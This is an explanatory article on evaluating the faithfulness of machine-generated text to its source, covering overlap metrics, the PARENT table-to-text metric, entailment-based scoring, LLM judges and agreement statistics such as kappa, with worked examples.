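# Measuring whether generated text is faithful to its source: automatic metrics, LLM judges and human raters

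## What faithfulness is and how two judgements of it are compared

Many computer programs write text from a given source, such as a table, document or conversation. They summarise a news article, describe a row of a table, or answer a question from a passage. The text is faithful if the source supports everything it states. Language models now do most of this work, and they write fluently whether or not they keep to the source. Researchers have therefore built several ways of scoring faithfulness, and the scores often disagree. The meaning of a disagreement depends on what each scorer counts as an error and how the comparison is calculated.

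### A patient record

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, a paper on training models to write more faithful text, illustrate the idea with a one-row table:

| Age | Sex | Symptoms | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Male | Persistent cough | Pneumonia | Antibiotics |

"A 45-year-old man with pneumonia is given antibiotics" is faithful because every part of it matches a cell in the table. Replacing "antibiotics" with "amoxicillin" makes the sentence unfaithful, because the table does not specify which antibiotic he was given. The new sentence may well be true anyway, since doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia.

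Factuality is truth about the world, whether or not the source mentions it. A text can also be faithful but false, for example if it repeats a wrong diagnosis that a clerk entered in the source. Papers don't always separate the two terms. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some papers take the source as the "fact", which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic scorers on 11 datasets, uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably. It is therefore safer to check what the raters compared the text with than to rely on the word in a paper's title.

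Researchers also disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never gives the year. They would accept such additions, because good human summarisers also draw on background knowledge. *TRUE* counts them as faults, because judgements of real-world truth vary with the rater's knowledge and beliefs. The stricter rule seems better for measurement, because a layman can see as well as a pharmacist that "amoxicillin" is not in the table, without knowing whether the drug is likely.

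An unfaithful statement either contradicts the source or adds something the source doesn't support. "A 21-year-old woman with pneumonia" is a contradiction because it conflicts with the age and sex given in the table. "Amoxicillin" is an unsupported addition because the table neither confirms nor excludes it. Much of the literature calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, though the match is rough. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic when it misuses material from the source. One of their examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former London mayor, when the article mentions Khan and the mayoralty but doesn't establish whether he ever held the post.

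A text can leave out details and still be faithful. "A 45-year-old man is given antibiotics" omits the cough and the pneumonia, but the table supports everything it says, so it is faithful by the definition. Some scorers mark it down anyway. Scorers that ignore omissions have the opposite weakness, because a text can score well by saying very little. Maynez and colleagues note that the first sentence of any document always follows from the document, so a program could get a perfect score by copying it.

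### One error makes the whole text unfaithful

Most definitions are strict about quantity. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a survey of the field, call an output unfaithful if it contains even one span of words that the input does not support. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, write the same rule as a minimum. Label each sentence 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not, and the text gets the lowest label among its sentences:

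F(text) = min(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ)

A three-sentence summary with one bad sentence scores 0, where an average would give 0.67. (Whether human raters actually apply the rule is another matter, and Zhang and colleagues doubt it.)

Under this rule, longer texts are less likely to count as faithful. If each sentence a system writes has an independent 95% chance of being faithful, about 86% of its three-sentence texts will be faithful, but only 66% of its eight-sentence texts. The four datasets that Zhang and colleagues study range from about two sentences per summary to more than eight, so their shares of faithful texts are not directly comparable.

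Raters may label word spans, sentences or whole texts. If a single error makes a text unfaithful, labels on spans or sentences determine the label for the whole text, but an "unfaithful" label on a ten-sentence text doesn't show where the error is. *TRUE* converts all annotations to a yes or no for the whole text, which requires choosing a rule for each dataset. In one dataset, three annotators labelled each sentence, and a summary counts as faithful only if a majority judged every sentence faithful. In another, annotators rated summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency, and a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it a 5. Ratings of 5, 5 and 4 therefore become "unfaithful", though the expert who gave the 4 may not have meant that.

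### The scorers

Overlap metrics are the oldest and take the least computation. They count the words, or sequences of words (n-grams), that a text shares with a reference text, a human-written or collected example of the output wanted for that source. BLEU, from machine translation, measures the fraction of the generated text's n-grams that occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, traditionally measures the fraction of the reference's n-grams that occur in the generated text.

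Take "A 45-year-old man with pneumonia is given antibiotics" as the reference, count "45-year-old" as one word, and score the amoxicillin version. Seven of its eight words occur in the reference. So do six of its seven two-word sequences, five of its six three-word sequences and four of its five four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four fractions, with a penalty for short texts that does not apply here:

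BLEU = (7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

ROUGE-1, which uses single words, is 7/8, and ROUGE-2, which uses two-word sequences, is 6/7. The table fully supports "For pneumonia, the male patient, 45, receives antibiotics", but this sentence scores much lower than the unfaithful one. It shares two of its eight words with the reference and no sequence of two or more words, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.25 and its ROUGE-2 and BLEU are both 0.

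That example was contrived, but real data show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.10 to 0.14 between metrics of this family and human annotations of summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect linear agreement and 0 is none. These correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they account for at most about 2% of the variation in the human labels.

Entailment models compare the generated text with the source instead of with a reference text. They are natural language inference (NLI) classifiers, which estimate the probability that a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Faithfulness metrics use the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. The order matters because "he is given amoxicillin" entails "he is given antibiotics", but not the other way round. The patient table contains only the second statement,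 so it does not entail the first. According to Li and colleagues, most metrics of this type use only the entailment probability.

Traditional NLI models learn from pairs of single sentences, which is awkward when the source is a long article. One early remedy, RankNLI, compares sentence with sentence. For each sentence t of the generated text it finds the source sentence s that supports it best, and then it averages over the n sentences of the text:

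score = (1/n) Σₜ maxₛ N(s, t)

where N(s, t) is the entailment probability. Two limits follow from the formula. A claim that rests on two source sentences together may get little support from either alone. And the average departs from the one-error rule, since nine fully supported sentences and one invented one come out at 0.9.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate a text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, prompt five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to output 1 or 0 for each sentence of a summary. This digit is the "hard" label. The "soft" label is the probability the model assigned to outputting 1 rather than 0, which can separate a confident yes from a marginal one. The prompt can define errors, including omissions, in ordinary language, but one has to test whether the model follows it.

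Researchers usually test automatic metrics and LLM judges against labels from human raters. The raters' instructions matter as much as an LLM judge's prompt, because the quality of the writing can easily sway their judgement of whether a text is faithful. Maynez and colleagues trained annotators through two pilot studies, told them firmly to judge only unsupported content and not the quality of the summary, and had them mark the unsupported spans. Three annotators judged each of 2,500 article-summary pairs.

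### Ratings and pairwise judgements

In a rating, the judge gives a single text a score or a yes/no label. In a pairwise judgement, the judge picks the more faithful of two texts and can usually call a tie. Duong and colleagues used pairwise judgements from both GPT-4 and humans, and reported how often each system's text won.

The two forms can disagree without anyone making a mistake. A rater who follows the one-error rule would call both the amoxicillin sentence and a sentence about a 21-year-old woman with a migraine unfaithful, while a pairwise judge would almost certainly prefer the amoxicillin sentence. So a system can win most of its comparisons and still produce mostly unfaithful texts. If two texts are both faithful but only one mentions the pneumonia, they should tie under the definition, but a judge who wants to pick a winner has an obvious reason to choose the fuller text.

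People seem to compare texts more consistently than they rate them. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on summaries in which annotators who picked the best and worst of a set gave more reliable results than annotators who rated texts one at a time. Raters who agree can still be wrong, for example if they all prefer fuller texts.

### Measuring agreement

For numerical scores, the usual statistic is a correlation. Pearson's correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlations use only the order of the scores. Spearman's applies Pearson's formula to the ranks, and Kendall's compares the number of pairs that both scorers put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. None of these detects that one scorer is uniformly harsher than the other, because the correlation is still 1 if one gives every text exactly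 two points less.

For yes/no labels, accuracy is the share of texts on which a scorer matches the labels treated as correct. It depends heavily on the share of texts that are faithful, which runs from 10.2% to 81.6% across the datasets that *TRUE* collects. A program that labels every text "unfaithful" would be 89.8% accurate on the dataset with the lowest share and 18.4% accurate on the one with the highest. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on faithful texts and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so this program would get 50% on both datasets. *TRUE* reports a related measure, the area under the ROC curve, which does not require a cut-off score to separate faithful from unfaithful texts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

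Kappa deals with two raters when neither is the authority. It compares their observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ that they would reach by chance if each kept the same proportions of yes and no:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Suppose raters X and Y each label 100 texts. In the table below, the top row is a balanced case for contrast, and the lower two rows use counts from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014).

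| Both say faithful | Only X does | Only Y does | Neither does | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the middle row, each rater calls 90 texts faithful. By chance they would both say "faithful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of texts and both say "unfaithful" on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The raters disagree on ten texts in every row, but kappa falls from 0.80 to below zero.

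Statisticians often treat this as a defect of kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, almost always on "individuals", but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend an alternative statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another alternative, which also stays close to the raw agreement when most items fall into one category.

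For faithfulness, though, the low kappa is useful. In the bottom row, X and Y each flagged five texts as unfaithful but had none in common. If the purpose is to catch unfaithful texts, that disagreement matters, and a coefficient near 0.9 would hide it. One remedy is to report agreement on each label separately, an idea Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to two earlier statisticians. In the middle row, X and Y each flagged ten texts and had five in common, so their agreement is 50% on "unfaithful" and 94% on "faithful". Two kappas are not comparable if they come from datasets with very different shares of faithful texts.

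Human raters do not reach high kappas when judging faithfulness. Li and colleagues cite a study of summaries in which three annotators reached a kappa of 0.58 on whether a text was faithful and 0.39 on the type of error. Zec and colleagues quote a convention that treats values above 0.6 as high agreement and values below 0.4 as discordance. When raters disagree this much, some of a metric's apparent errors, as measured against the raters' majority label, are due to noise in that label.

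### Ranking systems and judging single texts

Researchers can compare scorers on individual texts (item level) or on the average score of each generating system (system level). The results can be far apart. Suppose systems A, B and C each describe the same ten tables, and scorers X and Y label all 30 texts:

| System | X says faithful | Y says faithful | Both say faithful | Neither does | Texts on which X and Y agree |
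|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 5 of 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 of 10 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |

Both scorers rank A over B over C, with equal gaps, so the system-level correlation is 1. But they agree on only 15 of the 30 individual texts. X labels 60% of the texts faithful and Y labels 50%, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is 0. The system-level correlation hides these disagreements because they cancel out when each system's scores are averaged. Someone choosing a system could rely on either scorer here, but someone trying to stop unfaithful texts before a doctor reads them could not, since X and Y would block largely different ones. This is why *TRUE* objects to the field's habit of reporting system-level correlations and scores each example instead.

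The item-level correlation is also defined in more than one way. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, correlate the two scorers across different systems' summaries of each document, then average the results over documents. Zhang and colleagues instead compute a single correlation over all the summaries in a dataset. The per-document version removes the effect of some documents being harder than others. In the pooled version, two scorers may correlate partly because both give low scores on the same hard documents.

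System-level agreement is often higher than summary-level agreement, as *References Matter* (2025) found on SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries. But Bhandari and colleagues tested eight metrics on the output of 25 summarisers and found the reverse for most metrics on extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article. Their human scores measured how much of the reference's content a summary covered, not faithfulness, so the result is better evidence of how the two statistics can differ than of how faithfulness metrics behave.

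A system-level correlation is also calculated from few data points, one per system, and a couple of very bad systems that every scorer ranks last can raise it substantially. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recalculated the correlation using only pairs of systems whose automatic scores were as close as those of the systems researchers usually compare. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgements of summary quality then fell to nearly 0.

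## Word overlap with a table: the PARENT metric and 8,800 human comparisons

Overlap metrics only work if the reference text describes the source well. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) examines WikiBio, a dataset where it often doesn't. Lebret, Grangier and Auli built WikiBio from over 700,000 Wikipedia biographies for *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (2016). Each source is an infobox, the table of facts beside the article, and the reference text is the article's first sentence, which averages 26 words (*Table-to-Text*, 2018). Wikipedia's editors did not write these sentences to describe the infobox, so the sentences often include facts that the infobox lacks.

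Dhingra and colleagues asked three crowd workers per reference text whether the table supported all of it. By majority vote, the table supported only 38% of the reference texts. They call the other 62% divergent. The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.30. If individual votes split 38 to 62 like the majorities, chance agreement is about 53%, and a kappa of 0.30 means that two workers gave the same answer about 67% of the time. Dhingra and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to different views of what can reasonably be inferred from a table, such as whether someone born in Seattle is American. The 62% is a rough figure, but divergence is clearly common.

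Their running example is the drummer Michael Dahlquist. His reference text gives his dates of birth and death and calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. The infobox has the dates, his birthplace and his occupation, but no band. Dhingra and colleagues made up three candidate descriptions, which all begin with his name, his dates and "was a drummer". They scored them with BLEU, ROUGE and their own metric, PARENT:

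| The candidate continues | Does the infobox support it? | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | No | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (nothing more) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The candidate with the invented band has the highest BLEU score and shares "in the" and "band" with the reference. The candidate with the correct birthplace has the lowest ROUGE score. Only PARENT ranks the unfaithful text last, by a small margin. Under the one-error rule, the three texts would score 0, 1 and 1. PARENT also gives the two faithful candidates different scores, because a text scores higher when it covers more of the table.

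### How PARENT is calculated

The name stands for Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table. The calculation starts with w(g), an estimate of the probability that the table supports an n-gram g. In the simpler version, PARENT-W, this is just word overlap:

w(g) = (words of g that occur in the table) / (words in g)

The table's words include its attribute names as well as its values. With Dahlquist's table, "Seattle Washington" gets 1, "from Seattle" gets 1/2 and "Grateful Dead" gets 0. A second version, PARENT-C, estimates w(g) from how often words occur together in the tables and reference texts of the training data, so a word can get some credit even if it isn't in the table.

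Entailed precision measures how much of the generated text is correct. An n-gram earns a credit of 1 if it occurs in the reference, and otherwise it earns w(g):

Eₚ = (sum of the credits) / (number of n-grams in the generated text)

PARENT computes this for sequences of one to four words and takes the geometric mean, as BLEU does. A repeated sequence gets the automatic credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference.

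There are two recalls. Recall against the reference is the share of the reference's n-grams that the generated text reproduces, with each n-gram weighted by w(g):

Eᵣ(R) = (sum of w(g) over the n-grams shared with the reference) / (sum of w(g) over all the reference's n-grams)

This also combines the four lengths in a geometric mean. "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so a system loses nothing by leaving it out. Recall against the table takes each of the table's K entries, finds what fraction of its words occur in the text in the same order, and averages the fractions:

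Eᵣ(T) = (1/K) Σₖ LCS(rₖ, G) / |rₖ|

where rₖ is the value of entry k, |rₖ| is its length in words, G is the generated text and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence. A weight λ between 0 and 1 then combines the two recalls, and the final score is the usual F-score of precision and recall:

Eᵣ = Eᵣ(R)^(1−λ) × Eᵣ(T)^λ

PARENT = 2EₚEᵣ / (Eₚ + Eᵣ)

By default, 1−λ is the reference's recall against the table. If the reference covers little of the table, λ is large and the table gets more weight. On WikiBio, λ averages 0.6. A system's score is the mean of its texts' scores.

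The Dahlquist example is short enough to work by hand, using only single words and ignoring punctuation. The Grateful Dead candidate has 17 words, and 14 occur in the reference. The other three, "California", "Grateful" and "Dead", occur in neither the reference nor the table, so precision is 14/17. The Seattle candidate has 14 words, and 12 occur in the reference. Of the other two, "Washington" gets full credit because it appears in the table and "from" gets none, so precision is 13/14.

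Ten of the reference's words occur in the table, and the first two candidates have all of them except "Seattle", so their reference recall is 0.9. The infobox has eight entries: name, birth date, birthplace, death date, death place, genre, occupation and instrument. The name and occupation count in full. Each date counts for 2/3, because the infobox has the day before the month and the text has it after. The first two candidates therefore have a table recall of 3⅓ out of 8, and the Seattle candidate gets one more point for the birthplace. The reference's table recall is 0.48, so λ is 0.52.

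| Text | Precision | Reference recall | Table recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful Dead | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| "was a drummer" only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Seattle, Washington | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| The reference text itself (Silkworm) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The three candidates rank in the same order as in the published scores. The last row shows a weakness in the metric. The reference text scores higher than the short faithful description, even though it is unfaithful to the infobox, because precision gives full credit to anything in the reference. Dhingra and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system is very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" when the table doesn't contain it. That was reasonable for the small models of 2019, which were trained only on WikiBio. A current language model was probably trained on Dahlquist's Wikipedia article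 and could easily name the band. PARENT-T, a later variant that Li and colleagues describe, avoids the problem by scoring the text against the table alone.

Another weakness is that w(g) ignores how the table's words relate to each other. Dahlquist was born in Seattle and died in Skokie, but "born in Skokie" gets the same entailed precision as "born in Seattle" because both places are in the table. PARENT can therefore miss contradictions built from the table's own words. It can also penalise correct paraphrases. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) gives the example of "spouse", which is an entry in many infoboxes but hardly ever appears in the sentences, and recommends human evaluation when two models have similar PARENT scores.

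Table recall measures coverage, not faithfulness, although Duong and colleagues later used PARENT's recall as a faithfulness score. It also treats every entry as worth mentioning. *ToTTo* (2020) introduced a dataset in which the table cells to be described are highlighted, and it changes the formula to count only those cells towards table recall.

### What the workers compared

To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues collected eight comparisons for each of 1,100 WikiBio tables, 8,800 in total. In each comparison, a crowd worker saw a table and two descriptions of it and picked the better description. About 500 workers took part, but only one judged each pair.

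The instructions listed three criteria. A sentence was natural if a native speaker might have written it, faithful if it contained only information from the table, and informative if it captured the most important information. Workers were to count added information against faithfulness even if it was true. They could not call a tie, and were to use their best judgement if the sentences seemed similar.

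The descriptions came from 16 models and the reference texts. Thurstone's method, a statistical procedure, turned the wins and losses into one score per model. The best model family, a neural network that can copy words from the table, scored 0.40, compared with 0.20 for the reference texts. Two simpler neural networks scored −0.12 and −0.28, and a template system scored −0.19.

The template's low score suggests that faithfulness was not the main factor in the workers' choices. A template inserts table values into a fixed sentence, so it should rarely add anything unsupported. Yet it scored well below the reference texts, most of which contain unsupported additions. The workers presumably found its sentences stiff or short on detail, and the instructions allowed them to penalize that.

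### Agreement on systems

Dhingra and colleagues correlated each metric's system scores with the human scores within two groups of systems. The first group had four very different systems, one from each model family. The second had 13 settings of the best model that differed in how it searched for its output sentence. The second comparison is harder because the outputs are more alike, but it is closer to what developers do when they tune a model. The figures below are Pearson correlations, averaged over 500 random resamples of the tables.

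| Metric | Compared with | Four systems | 13 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Reference | 0.518 | −0.585 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.548 | 0.407 |
| BLEU-T | Reference, with table values as extra references | 0.688 | 0.587 |
| RG-F | Table | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| PARENT-W | Reference and table | 0.912 | 0.763 |

A developer who used ROUGE to choose among the 13 settings would have tended to pick the ones the workers liked least. Unsupported additions in the references are only part of the reason. When Dhingra and colleagues kept only the tables whose references were fully supported, BLEU's correlation with the workers' ratings across the 13 settings got worse. Those references tend to leave out much of the table, so a system that includes more gets a lower BLEU score, though the workers didn't mark it down. PARENT's correlation stayed high whatever the share of divergent references.

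RG-F uses a trained model to extract facts from the generated text and compares them with the table. It matches PARENT-W exactly on the 13 settings, even though its extraction model has an F-score of only 35%. PARENT's main advantage there is that it is easier to use, because it needs no trained model.

The 0.912 is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only four data points, and a Pearson correlation over four points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 0.763 is firmer evidence because it rests on 13 points, for which the threshold is about 0.55. The published margin of ±0.03 on the 0.912 covers the choice of tables but not the choice of systems, and four other systems might have given a quite different figure. Some later work also quotes too high a number. *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text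 Generation* (2020) gives PARENT's correlation as 0.913, which is the average over the two groups after Dhingra and colleagues had tuned λ to fit the same human judgements. Without tuning, the average is 0.838.

Dhingra and colleagues then removed parts of the formula. Without w(g), the average correlation fell from 0.838 to 0.168. Without table recall (λ = 0), it fell to 0.328, which is lower than BLEU's 0.478. Without its reward for coverage, then, the rest of PARENT, including the precision term that penalises unsupported additions, agrees only weakly with the workers' judgements.

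This limits what the study can establish about faithfulness. A worker who prefers one text may have preferred its style, accuracy or level of detail, and the data don't record which. The 13 settings are more informative than the four systems because all 13 produced fluent text and differed mainly in how much they included and how accurate it was, so naturalness probably mattered less. But the preferences still don't separate amount from accuracy, so a metric could reach a good correlation by measuring only the amount.

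### Agreement on single pairs

Dhingra and colleagues also counted how often each metric gave the higher score to the text the worker chose. Random guessing would get 50%. BLEU got 55.6%, RG-F 58.8%, PARENT-W 59.8% and PARENT-C 60.6%.

These low figures are compatible with a high correlation across systems. Suppose workers and PARENT each prefer system A's text to system B's on 72% of tables, independently of each other. They agree on 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 60% of pairs, yet both rank A above B overall. A metric can reach 60% agreement while measuring nothing about a particular text except the general quality of the system that wrote it.

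Noise in the human choices also lowers the figure. If each worker has a 75% chance of picking the text that most people would prefer, a perfect metric would match only 75% of the choices, and a metric that was right on 70% of pairs would match 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%. Because only one worker judged each pair, we can't tell from the study how noisy the choices were, or how far 60% falls below the achievable maximum.

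Other kinds of generated text show the same gap. In machine translation, BLEU's correlation with human scores is above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for single segments, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019). *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) tested 21 metrics and found them reasonable for comparing systems but unreliable for single sentences.

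Averaging removes random error but leaves systematic error. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, separated the two for translation and summarisation metrics. On the SummEval summaries, ROUGE and the human ratings ranked two systems differently in about 30% of cases. Nearly all of this error was systematic, so scoring more summaries would hardly have reduced it. Similarly, if the WikiBio workers and PARENT both give higher scores to fuller texts, that shared bias remains after averaging and produces a high correlation, whether or not either set of scores reflects faithfulness.

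### Separate ratings for meaning and fluency

Asking raters about meaning and style separately gives better evidence. The WebNLG challenge did this for systems that describe sets of one to five facts, such as "John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio". People wrote its reference texts specifically to describe the facts, so divergence is less of a problem. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, explains how the ratings were made: three crowd workers rated each text from nine systems on 223 inputs, with separate three-point scales for semantic adequacy, grammar and fluency. Dhingra and colleagues report these system-level correlations:

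| Metric | Semantics | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.775 | 0.811 |
| PARENT-W | 0.887 | 0.768 |
| PARENT-C | 0.877 | 0.809 |

PARENT tracks meaning better than fluency, as one would hope of a metric that uses the source, and BLEU does the opposite. The semantics rating covers more than faithfulness, though, because raters judge whether the text correctly represents the data, which gives them a reason to penalise omissions too. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) also found that the raters tended to mark down accurate texts for bad grammar.

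PARENT's lead over older metrics is doubtful here as well. Dhingra and colleagues compare it with ROUGE and METEOR, an overlap metric that also matches synonyms and word stems. Their results for those two metrics are identical to three decimal places on every scale, including 0.576 for semantics, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) recalculated the correlations with the semantic ratings in *XQDT* and got 0.868 for METEOR and 0.882 for PARENT at the system level. On single texts, METEOR was slightly ahead, at 0.799 against 0.792. When the reference texts are good, adding the table seems to improve little on METEOR.

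*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) correlated metrics with human ratings of individual texts on both WebNLG and WikiBio, and WikiBio was harder. On WebNLG, PARENT's correlation was 0.64 for semantics and 0.47 for fluency. (The semantics figure is lower than Efimov-Zhang and colleagues' 0.79, possibly because *Data-QuestEval* included a tenth system.) On WikiBio, with three recent models and 200 tables, PARENT's correlation was 0.095 for semantics, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and −0.01 for fluency. No metric did well, and the best reached only 0.18 for semantics. The test was difficult because the tables are about ten times larger than WebNLG's inputs and all three models were fluent. Still, PARENT had its best results on WikiBio, and they largely disappear when it is compared with ratings of a single text's meaning.

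Overall quality ratings can also fail to reflect unsupported additions. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested metrics against ratings of restaurant descriptions from the E2E dataset. PARENT's correlation with rated quality was 0.10 for systems and 0.14 for single texts, against 0.58 and 0.25 for BLEU. Several other metrics report precision and recall separately, and for each of them recall followed the ratings more closely than precision did. The raters also agreed more about missing information (Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient similar to kappa, was 0.37) than about added information (0.10). These raters seem to have judged quality more by completeness than by faithfulness, which supports the same suspicion about the WikiBio preferences.

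Overlap with a reference and support from the table can still move in opposite directions. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) tested LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They used ToTTo, where the highlighted cells are meant to reduce divergence. When the prompt included five example descriptions instead of none, BLEU rose from 11.3 to 22.0 on its 100-point scale, but the average entailment score against the table fell from 0.78 to 0.52. The examples presumably taught the model to write like the references but not to stay closer to the cells. The fall can't be checked against human labels, because Merimi and colleagues collected them only for prompts with three examples, where 47% of 30 LLaDA outputs were judged faithful.

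*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split on WebNLG with six current models. Metrics that use reference texts had rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.92 with one another, but only 0.06 to 0.36 with an LLM judge of faithfulness.

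## Entailment models applied to text generated from data

Entailment models need no reference text, but they take sentences as input, not tables. Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner solve this in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* by turning each record of the data into a short sentence.

A record has a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Blue Spice, area, riverside". A template for the predicate turns the record into a sentence, "Blue Spice is located in the riverside". If the predicate has no template, a universal one gives "The area of Blue Spice is riverside". Dušek and Kasner used RoBERTa, already trained on general sentence pairs, as the entailment model and did not train it further.

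The model then makes two kinds of check. To find omissions, it takes the generated text as the premise and tests whether each record's sentence follows from it. To find additions, it takes all the records' sentences together as the premise and tests whether the text follows from them. A check passes if entailment is more probable than contradiction or neither. The score is the lowest entailment probability in any check:

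score = min( N(text, record₁), …, N(text, recordₙ), N(all records, text) )

N is again the entailment probability, with the premise first. The example below uses invented probabilities and three records about a patient, who is 45, has pneumonia and takes antibiotics.

| Check | "The 45-year-old patient has pneumonia and takes amoxicillin" | "The 45-year-old patient takes antibiotics" |
|---|---|---|
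| Text entails "The patient is 45 years old" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Text entails "The patient has pneumonia" | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Text entails "The patient takes antibiotics" | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All three records entail the text | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Score | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The second text is faithful but gets the lower score because it omits the pneumonia. The last check measures faithfulness alone, and it gives 0.06 and 0.96. Dušek and Kasner recommend using only this check when a system is free to choose which records to mention.

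The last check also covers contradictions, since a text that conflicts with the records doesn't follow from them. However, the model doesn't reliably identify which kind of error it has found. In the paper's example, the records describe Blue Spice as a riverside pub, and the text includes an invitation to bring kids. Nothing in the records conflicts with that, but the model gave contradiction a probability of 0.72.

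### Tests on WebNLG and E2E

For WebNLG, Dušek and Kasner counted a text as correct if its average rating from crowd workers was at least 2.5 on a three-point scale for meaning. The metric's classification matched this label for 77.5% of 2,230 texts. About half the texts counted as incorrect, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The Spearman correlation between the metric's scores and the average ratings was 0.63. BLEU and METEOR, which compare texts with references, had reached 0.59 and 0.73 on the same data.

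Dušek and Kasner then reread 100 of the texts on which the metric and the label disagreed. They sided with the raters on 51 and with the metric on 42. In the other seven, both were wrong or the case was unclear. One text put a university "in the state of alba", exactly as the data did, but its ratings averaged 2.33, so it counted as incorrect. The metric's mistakes often came from bad templates. It rejected "aenir is written in english" because the template had produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", which doesn't suggest that Aenir is a book.

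If those proportions hold for all the disagreements, corrected labels would raise the accuracy to about 87%. That estimate is probably too high, because Dušek and Kasner were judging their own metric and didn't recheck the texts on which it agreed with the raters, where any correction could only lower the accuracy.

The crowd ratings of E2E's restaurant descriptions overstated the number of errors, so Dušek and Kasner took their labels from a hand-written script that searches each text for phrases expressing each value. The metric's results matched the script's labels on 93.3% of 13,230 texts, or 91.1% if the type of error also had to match. Templates mattered more here: using only the universal template cut the 93.3% to 87.4%.

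Again they reread 100 disagreements. They judged the metric right in 45, the script right in 34, and 18 unclear (the published counts add up to 97). The script had not recognized "for all the family" as meaning that a restaurant is family-friendly. It also ignores additions such as "beautiful" or "with full service" because it has no rule for them. High agreement with this script is therefore weak evidence that the metric can detect freely invented details.

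Some of the metric's errors are also debatable. E2E's conventions accept "adult only" as a description of a restaurant that is not family-friendly, but the metric rejected it. Under a strict definition of faithfulness, the metric was right, because a restaurant can be a poor choice for families without excluding children.

Two smaller samples had expert labels. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

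| Texts | Experts found an error | Metric flagged these | Metric flagged correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 from one generating system | 38 | 36 | 7 of 362 |
| 200 written by people | 80 | 50 | 30 of 120 |

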